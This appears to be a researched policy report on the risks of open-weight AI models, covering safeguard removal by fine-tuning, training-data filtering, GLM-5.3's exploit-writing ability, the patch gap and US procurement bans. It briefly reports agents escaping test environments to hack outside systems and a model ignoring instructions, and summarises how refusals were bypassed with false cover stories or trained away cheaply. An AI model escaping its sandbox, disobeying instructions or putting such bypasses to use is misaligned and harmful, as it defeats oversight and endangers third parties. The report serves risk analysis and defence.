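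The assumed budget also left some attacks untested. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that someone could put the missing documents back through a longer round of training. A state could afford that, and a budget that is too small one year may be enough a few years later as computing gets cheaper. A novice probably lacks the expertise to build the biology datasets, but could download a version of the model that somebody else had trained.

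Tests of ability can also miss indirect risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring would make the search harder. OpenAI's biology and hacking scores for gpt-oss do not measure this risk.

Testing a model before release is still useful, but the results can become outdated as tools improve. A developer could repeat the tests every year with current tools and, if the scores rose, tell defenders what to prepare for.

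### The price of removing safeguards

Removing a model's refusals costs much less than adding new abilities, for which OpenAI's hypothetical attacker needed a large budget. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, for under $200 of computing. OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend at least 5,000 times as much.

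People can also remove safeguards by accident. In research that the same paper cites, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A law firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents may therefore make it less safe, and should test it again.

Researchers have tried to build "tamper-resistant" safeguards that withstand this. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have broken some of the best methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A model that still contains the knowledge needs only a little more training to use it again.

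### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which appeared in the same month as gpt-oss. They filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on such documents. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. The filtering did no visible damage to the models' other abilities.

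Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of 3,000 books. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that one such attack on a model of this size costs about $50 of computing if the attacker already has suitable text. The main obstacle is collecting that much specialised text, which takes knowledge and time that a casual misuser is unlikely to have. A well-funded laboratory could manage it.

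The filtered models could also still use dangerous information they had not learned if it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. Access to a web browser was one of the main reasons the biology version of gpt-oss improved, so an attacker would probably try a search tool early. Filtering forces the attacker to find the information first, so it protects knowledge that people rarely write down more than facts that a search engine can return.

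OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data shows that partial filtering may achieve little. Besides removing hazardous documents, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets, which still left a great deal of biology in the training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than they would have expected.

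### Tamper resistance in 2026

*Deep Ignorance* was an early result, and later work has strengthened the case for acting during the main phase of training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. For the same loss of unwanted knowledge, it did less damage to the model's other knowledge. It also resisted hostile fine-tuning and worked better on larger models. The protein study found a similar pattern in models that learn from protein sequences. Filtering out viral proteins made these models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models.

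In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and, during training, also repeatedly pushed it to get worse at predicting the unwanted material. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. An attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone to make the model match an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers. The model had only a billion parameters, and being able to predict medical papers is not the same as being able to apply the knowledge in them. But a factor of 20 would matter if it held for larger models, because attackers would have to find much more text, which is harder to get than computing power.

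Safeguards added after training have done worse. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined TAR and SEAM, two prominent safeguards designed to withstand hostile fine-tuning. The attackers used two known techniques that involved no fine-tuning, and between 16% and 96% of their harmful requests succeeded, depending on the model and the test. The main finding is that a safeguard can withstand the attack it was designed for and still fail against an easier one. The study also proposes a defence that lowers the attacks' success rates.

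Such claims are difficult to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. To address it, the paper applied a common set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. A shared test makes it harder for a safeguard's inventors to choose only attacks it can withstand.

The results for and against can be reconciled, because the attacks on TAR and SEAM bring out knowledge that the model already has and should work much less well on a model that never acquired it. Filtering the training data is therefore more promising, but nobody has shown that it works in the largest models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* calls for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters and warns that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses,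 or from a few examples in a prompt. Mistral Large 4, one of the leading open-weight models of late 2026, has a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the models in these experiments.

Filtering training data also works better for some dangers than for others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. Hacking ability is harder to separate from useful skills, because in Claude Mythos Preview it came from general progress in coding and reasoning, which customers want. Removing enough text to make a model bad at finding software flaws would probably make it bad at repairing them, and perhaps at programming in general. For hacking, a publisher therefore has to rely more on testing what the model can do and deciding whether to release it.

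### What recent publishers report

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI's test did. Casper and colleagues could name only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines trained a version of Inkling to stop refusing requests, which corresponds to the first step of OpenAI's method.

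Meta at first offered Muse Spark 1.2 only as a hosted model, but on October 15 it published weights for a version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds for release in the company's framework for severe risks. The post refers readers to a model card for detailed results, and Meta promises a full evaluation report later. The post does not mention a version fine-tuned for harm.

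A determined user can train the extra safety away, so the thresholds matter more. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model's score in the first two can depend a lot on whether the testers removed its refusals first, as the Gryphon results for gpt-oss showed. Publishing the evaluation report before the weights would have let outsiders check this while Meta could still change its mind. Hardware requirements offer limited protection, since Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers. Meta has been more careful with its strongest system. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that the company wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

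Amazon released Ergo on December 1 and introduced it mainly with performance figures. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 71.3% for the hosted Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus did much better on Amazon's private coding tasks. Strong coding ability is a reason to look closely at a model's hacking ability. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) applied Amazon's safety framework to another of its models, Nova 2.0 Lite, and evaluated the risks from weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and automated AI research. An equivalent assessment of Ergo would have to include fine-tuned copies, because Amazon advertises that customers can customise the model with their own data.

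METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, includes Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment among the twelve company policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, alongside those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. A policy describes what a company intends to do, so it can't replace results for a particular model. But Nvidia's models may need less scrutiny than the others for now. In Amazon's comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7% on DeepSWE and solved none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on the command line.

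The French company Mistral opened a hosted preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6 and announced that the weights would follow by the end of the month. In the meantime, it gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" so that they could look for problems. This was closer to OpenAI's method than a test of the ordinary product would have been, because the testers could see what the model does with fewer restrictions. It also let outsiders examine the model before its release became irreversible.

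Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the weights came out on October 29, after three more weeks of training. In that time the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. Any conclusions the partners drew from the early October preview therefore applied to a weaker model than the one Mistral published. A developer that wants to rely on outside testing should stop improving the model while the tests run, or repeat the most important tests at the end.

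Mistral's main safety figure for the final version of Mistral Large 4 is its refusal rate. The model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, more than any other open model in the comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51% and GLM-5.3 refused 87%. Mistral's figure applies only to the model as shipped, and this same limitation led OpenAI to test modified copies of gpt-oss. Mistral Large 4 still does well at finding and repairing flaws, which shows that a developer can train a model to refuse attackers without making it useless to defenders.

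Mistral also advertises the model's hacking ability. On one test, in which a model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it, the preview scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Mistral argues that such refusals, or a sudden loss of access, could hurt defenders in the middle of an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI relax refusals only for vetted customers. A publisher of weights does not have that option, so it needs enough evidence before the release to justify giving everybody the same tool.

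gpt-oss was an easier case. In 2025 it could not complete a simulated attack even after OpenAI had trained it for hacking, so removing its safeguards gave an attacker little. Mistral's preview solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of security challenges that OpenAI had also used while training gpt-oss. For a model this capable, the most useful result to publish would be what it can do in a simulated network after someone has removed its refusals and trained it for the task.

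## GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with advanced hacking ability

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because it could write working exploits for widely used software. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did this nearly as often. Its Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), announced the model on August 14 and published its weights two weeks later, according to NIST's account in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

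In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued in a joint report that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind American ones in cybersecurity. They cited two findings about Zhipu's newest open-weight model, GLM-5.3. Anthropic had found it comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, and NIST had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Anthropic published its results on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which also quotes the NIST finding that CAISI had published on September 17.

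### Who tested the model, and on what

Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the company's own scores. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the results from Anthropic and CAISI. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests by the security firm Irregular.

| Evaluator | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | CyberGym: finding vulnerabilities | 84.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% |
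| Zhipu | ExploitGym: writing exploits, with a six-hour limit | 130 of 869 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 293 of 869 |
| CAISI | ExploitBench: exploiting known Chrome bugs, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
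| Irregular | Attacks on simulated networks, 13 scenarios | 3 completed at least once | Best result so far for an open-weight model |

Anthropic's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, 50 successes in 410 attempts (12%), is lower than CAISI's because the two evaluators scored the test differently. Anthropic counted only finished exploits, while CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for milestones on the way to an exploit. GLM-5.3 therefore often makes substantial progress toward an exploit but less often completes one. Both evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the scores compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

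The difference between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be chance, which supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos Preview at this task. But by September Mythos Preview was no longer the best American model, so Anthropic could call the two models similar while CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier.

Even success rates of 4% and 6% matter, because an attacker who can run the model many times needs only one success. Claude Opus 4.6 and Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero on the same test. In a more realistic trial that Vonk describes, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome bug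 into a working attack in eight hours, a run that would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

Irregular's 13 scenarios cover what an attacker does after getting into a network. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, moved between machines and wrote its own tools to extract data.

In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had partly memorised the original code, which contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the correct version can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so the finding casts more doubt on tests of finding flaws in public code generally than on GLM-5.3's rank among models. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced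 memorised code after Irregular told it not to, which should concern a defender who wants to give the model access to a live system.

Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on October 30 and also found that the ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

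Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released in June. All of the gains came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on tasks and feedback. Zhipu wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during this stage. Few attackers could match Zhipu's budget or expertise, but the result shows how much post-training can improve a model within two months. Publishers whose worst-case tests include only a little fine-tuning may therefore underestimate how capable their models could become with more training.

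### Zhipu's safeguards and the cost of removing them

Zhipu recognised the danger and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its security. It gave trusted partners access in the meantime. In August, Axios reported that the company admitted it would lose control once the weights were public. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Zhipu also presented a ledger of vulnerability disclosures.

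According to Baptista and Chen's wire report on the launch, Zhipu said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Zhipu intended these protections to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching security or running an authorised test. Only the refusal training is certain to remain when someone else runs a copy of the model.

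Fasano and colleagues tested that remaining layer in simulated situations and got past it 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack. The least successful attack was a false cover story, which anyone who can send the model a message can try. The more successful attacks required control over the model that Anthropic's API does not give customers. None of the attacks worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

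According to Vonk, Anthropic permanently removed GLM-5.3's refusals using about $4,400 of computing. The model had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused between 2% and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about $1,200, and the House committee similarly put the cost at "a few thousand dollars." Most misusers would pay less than $4,400, because modified versions were online within days of the release.

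Hardware is a bigger obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs data-centre equipment, which an attacker would usually have to rent. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads in one month and listed 37 compressed versions, which need less memory. It is hard to estimate from this how many people have run the model, because one company may download the files many times and the count excludes copies shared elsewhere.

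Fasano and colleagues wrote that Zhipu had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That seems unfair given two weeks of work, but it reasonably describes what was left for an attacker to overcome. Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells access to models whose weights it keeps and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But other evaluators have reached similar conclusions about Zhipu's models. CAISI, for example, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits.

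*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. A delay longer than two weeks would have given Zhipu's trusted partners more time to find and repair flaws. Two weeks is very short for that work, since Anthropic's partners had found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

### How much time withholding a model buys

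August 28, two weeks after Zhipu's announcement, was 143 days, or a little under five months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. The "five months" in the House report runs to September, when Anthropic published its comparison, but attackers could download the model before then.

This is a measure of what Anthropic gained by not publishing the weights in April. It is less clear what it gained by also withholding the model from ordinary hosted customers. If it had sold Mythos Preview with strong filters, as it sold Fable 5 in June, the filters would have stopped some attackers, but others would have got useful help sooner.

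This result comes from one pair of models and could be a coincidence, so a broader comparison is useful. AISI's July analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models. AISI gave both kinds of model the same tests, matched each open model with the closed model that performed most similarly, and counted the months between their release dates. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but not GLM-5.3.

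Part of the evidence came from 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program without its source code or breaking an encryption scheme. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for a technical person without security training to suitable for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

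AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The one it describes in detail, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, so on average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

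AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. If the model has the skills but loses track, the gap could close sooner, because users of a downloaded model can add better software for managing long tasks themselves.

Other evaluations of the gap give a similar range.

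| Measure | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Anthropic's exploit tests, by release date | GLM-5.3 | Just under 5 months |

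Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is the source of Epoch AI's figure, which conflicts with the House committees' view that a six-month lead no longer exists. CAISI's figure supports the committees. Neither figure is wrong, because the size of the gap depends on which tests an evaluator includes. In Zhipu's own results, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many of the tasks that involved turning vulnerabilities into exploits.

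The gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Progress can also be sudden. In July 2026, CAISI gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, which was already higher than GLM-5.2's score. Two months later, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score nearly twice as high as Kimi K3's.

If the same range applied to Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to vetted users on June 9, a comparable open-weight model would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI warns against such projections. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made a jump in April, but GLM-5.2 had matched models from before it, and AISI did not know whether open models would make the same jump. GLM-5.3 has since made much of it on exploit tests, but nobody has shown that the next step will take equally long.

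### When a repair helps the attacker

A five-month head start is worth less if it ends before users have installed the fixes. Open-source developers usually publish the code for a fix before the update reaches everyone, and anyone who reads that code can work out what was wrong. Security specialists call the delay between publication and update the patch gap.

Lee (2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Writing such an exploit used to take a skilled person so long that most users had the update first.

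This makes the timing of Project Glasswing's repairs more important. Partners who used Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and each public fix gives someone with a downloaded model a clue to the flaw it repairs. Until August, few attackers could use those clues quickly. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that exploitation of known but unpatched vulnerabilities would probably increase over the following months. Lee's experiment shows that the means now exist, but not that criminals have used GLM-5.3 this way. Shipping fixes sooner after publishing them would help software makers against attackers with any model.

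### The South Korean breaches

Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committee calls this an early warning and cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source penetration testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Security firms use such tools to attack a client's systems with permission and find weaknesses before criminals do.

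The committee was investigating American companies' use of Chinese models and did not examine the banks' systems itself, so its account of the tool and the model relies on those public reports. The breaches came only weeks after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, but the model involved was reportedly DeepSeek's, so they are not evidence of what GLM-5.3 has done.

They are not straightforward evidence about downloaded weights either. DeepSeek publishes weights and also sells API access to its models, and an attacker could connect a testing tool to either one. DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account if the attacker used its API, but it would have seen nothing if the attacker ran a private copy. If that copy ran on rented machines, the cloud company probably would not have known what the model was doing.

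Suppose instead that the attacker had needed a hosted model with strong controls, such as Claude or GPT. Its developer would have had several chances to interfere:

- Filters could have refused requests to write exploits or extract data.
- Monitoring could have flagged one account that was probing several banks within a few days.
- The developer could have suspended that account and warned the banks the attacker had not yet reached.
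- Its records could have shown investigators which systems the attacker had tried, and when.

A penetration testing tool sends much the same requests whether or not the bank has agreed to the test, so the developer would have needed to vet the customer first, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for trusted access. It would also have needed to act quickly. The South Korean attacks took only days, while unauthorized users kept their access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. A response that slow would have preserved evidence but would not have protected any of the banks.

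Suspension would also have worked only while the attacker had no alternative model. An attacker using an open-source tool can try another model after losing access to one. As downloadable models become more capable, the developer of a hosted model achieves less by closing an account.

The case may be better evidence about the banks' defences than about what the best AI models can do. In AISI's simulated networks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was well behind the best closed models. If a DeepSeek model of roughly that ability was enough to help breach a major bank, withholding the weights of only the very best models would not have prevented the attack. A full run with V4-Pro also cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and cheap models let an attacker try many targets and abandon those that resist.

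### Defenders, hosted models and the problem of attribution

Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that the company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few companies. Zhipu released OpenVuln alongside the model, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to look for vulnerabilities in code.

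There is good evidence that defenders benefit from such models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run, which matters to the small teams Zhipu had in mind.

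OpenAI's models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate it. The incident shows that whether a model is open or hosted can be a poor guide to whether it causes harm. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a series of cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers, in which agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. These cases show that hosted models can do damage, but they are weaker evidence about criminal use because they happened during testing and nobody had asked the models to attack those targets.

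Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle said its own system had outperformed Mythos in several tests. This lowers the risk that GLM-5.3 adds from well-equipped attackers. It is less reassuring for a small company whose likely attackers used to lack such skills, because Anthropic's browser trial needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention.

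To blame an attack on a particular set of weights, an investigator would have to show that the attacker used them and that the attack would otherwise have failed or done less damage. Neither is easy to show. An exploit carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it, and someone may have renamed or modified the model. A tool's configuration on a captured server might name the model, but investigators would still have to separate the model's contribution from the attacker's skill and the victim's weaknesses.

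The same difficulty makes a lack of confirmed attacks hard to interpret. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic's tests measured performance in isolated environments and did not confirm any misuse. Zhipu can't determine whether attacks have occurred, because it has no records of what people do with copies of GLM-5.3 on other machines.

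## What can be done about Chinese models already downloaded

Zhipu cannot recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded, and the US government has little power over copies abroad. American officials can still try to influence who uses such models, which companies distribute them and how well potential victims defend themselves. Members of Congress worry that American companies will depend on Chinese models and that attackers will use those models against American targets. Most of the measures they have proposed would do more to reduce dependence than to prevent attacks, because rules are much easier to enforce against companies than against criminals with private copies.

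### What the House committees found

On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report based on a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models.

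They looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models for work that cost at least $5,000 in computing. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot AI. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, so the government could not have learned from sales records that they used these models.

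In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, since people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products.

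The comparison is right about tracing but weaker about how hard the models are to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch most uses to another model almost immediately, although replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The developer also can't switch off a downloaded model remotely, though the model could still have flaws from its training. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts included politically sensitive topics.

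The committees made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- create an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for recording where models come from
- introduce an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
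- evaluate Chinese models systematically

The ban would also cover the government's own systems, with a narrow process for waivers. Other recommendations deal with sharing threat information, deterring illicit distillation and working with allies. None of the 12 recommendations is binding unless Congress or a federal agency acts on it.

### Advisories and faster patching

The government can warn people without any new law. On September 8, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The three immediate actions in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) are for American AI developers, and all are voluntary:

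1. Detect suspicious accounts, for example new ones that immediately use their maximum allowance.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training.
3. Share information with other developers, cloud companies and resellers, because distillers spread their requests across many services.

These steps could make the next Chinese model weaker or more expensive to train, but they don't affect GLM-5.3 or any other model that people have already downloaded. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot AI distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. Moonshot could run that model on its own machines, so OpenAI had no account to suspend and could not alter the model's answers.

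Anthropic described similar defences in October. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the company restricted changes to a conversation's history, banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. According to Anthropic, these measures reduced the amount of reasoning text a distiller could extract by 90% to 99%, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At Anthropic's scale, even that rate affects many people. If answers are subtly altered, as the agencies suggest, a customer flagged by mistake may never find out why the model got worse.

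For models that are already public, advising the likely victims is more useful. Software makers can narrow the patch gap, which GLM-5.3 exploited in the Firefox tests, by shipping an update as soon as the fix becomes visible. Their customers can install updates automatically. Neither step requires knowing which weights an attacker used.

Faster patching has risks, because an update that a hospital installs without testing may break equipment that depends on the old version. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already have more reported flaws than they can fix, and owners of old industrial machines may have no update to install. The House committees want to strengthen defences, but software makers and their customers will have to do most of the work.

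### Knowing which models are running

A company can't replace a model, or check it for a newly discovered flaw, if it doesn't know it is using that model. An AI bill of materials would record each product's base model and version, who modified the model and where it runs. Suppliers would pass this record on to their customers. If researchers then found a dangerous flaw in one version of Qwen, every company in the supply chain could search its records for that version.

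Composer 2 shows why customers might want a disclosure duty. Anysphere knew it had started from a Moonshot model, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. Under a disclosure duty, Cursor's customers could have known from the start. The duty would work less well if the supplier itself had bought a renamed model and believed the seller's account of its origin. Someone with both sets of weights can compare them for signs of common origin, but a customer who only sends requests to a hosted product has to guess from its behaviour.

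DoorDash's answer to the committees suggests that a large company can assemble such a list. It left out uses below a $5,000 threshold, which is reasonable for measuring dependence on China but less so for security, since a cheap experiment may have access to confidential files. Keeping a complete record would be a burden for a start-up whose engineers try several new models a month. A sensible rule might require full records only when a model handles sensitive data or can act on other systems.

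An inventory lets lawful users act on advisories and bans. It does not remove any models, and attackers will not keep one. No federal law requires private companies to keep an inventory, and the committees' version is still a proposal.

### Bans in government procurement

Governments have set their strictest rules for their own purchases. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products. The order also covers products that other companies build on DeepSeek's technology and sell under their own names.

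DHS used a 2018 law on risks in the government's supply chain, under which a council of federal agencies reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation. DHS can then exclude the supplier from civilian agencies, the Defense Department from defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence from intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The power is therefore fairly quick to use against a named company, but each of the three can act only for its own part of the government.

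Most of the risks that DHS cited concern DeepSeek's hosted service, which runs on servers in China. The order warns that officials' prompts could reach the Chinese authorities. An agency that ran the weights on its own machines would not send prompts to China. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, the only cited risk that clearly applies to a private copy.

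Agencies that needed a DeepSeek product for essential work had 60 days to ask for an exception. The order is dated July 24, but the government did not publish it until October 20. If the 60 days ran from July, they ended in September, before publication would have alerted many suppliers.

Contractors face a harder problem because it may be unclear which uses of a model are banned. Discussing an earlier order against the software company Acronis, the National Law Review advised contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they sell or use the excluded products, but noted that the rules didn't make clear what counts as "use." A contractor might run a DeepSeek derivative only in its own customer service, separate from any government work. If it can't tell whether that counts, it will probably replace the model to be safe. Zhou expects this caution to spread among companies that serve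 federal agencies or regulated industries.

Some states acted long before DHS. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia. One governor's order barred DeepSeek from government devices and from state wireless networks, for anyone who connected to them. Blocking a network can stop people from reaching DeepSeek's app, but it does not affect someone who has the weights on a laptop and can run the model offline.

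The DHS order names only DeepSeek, so it doesn't cover GLM-5.3. Several proposals are broader:

| Measure | What it would cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order | DeepSeek and products built on it, in civilian agencies | Adopted |
| No Adversarial AI Act | AI models from all foreign adversaries, in federal systems | Not passed as of October 19 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Models from "foreign entities of concern" and software that relies on them, in federal agencies | Introduced October 1 |
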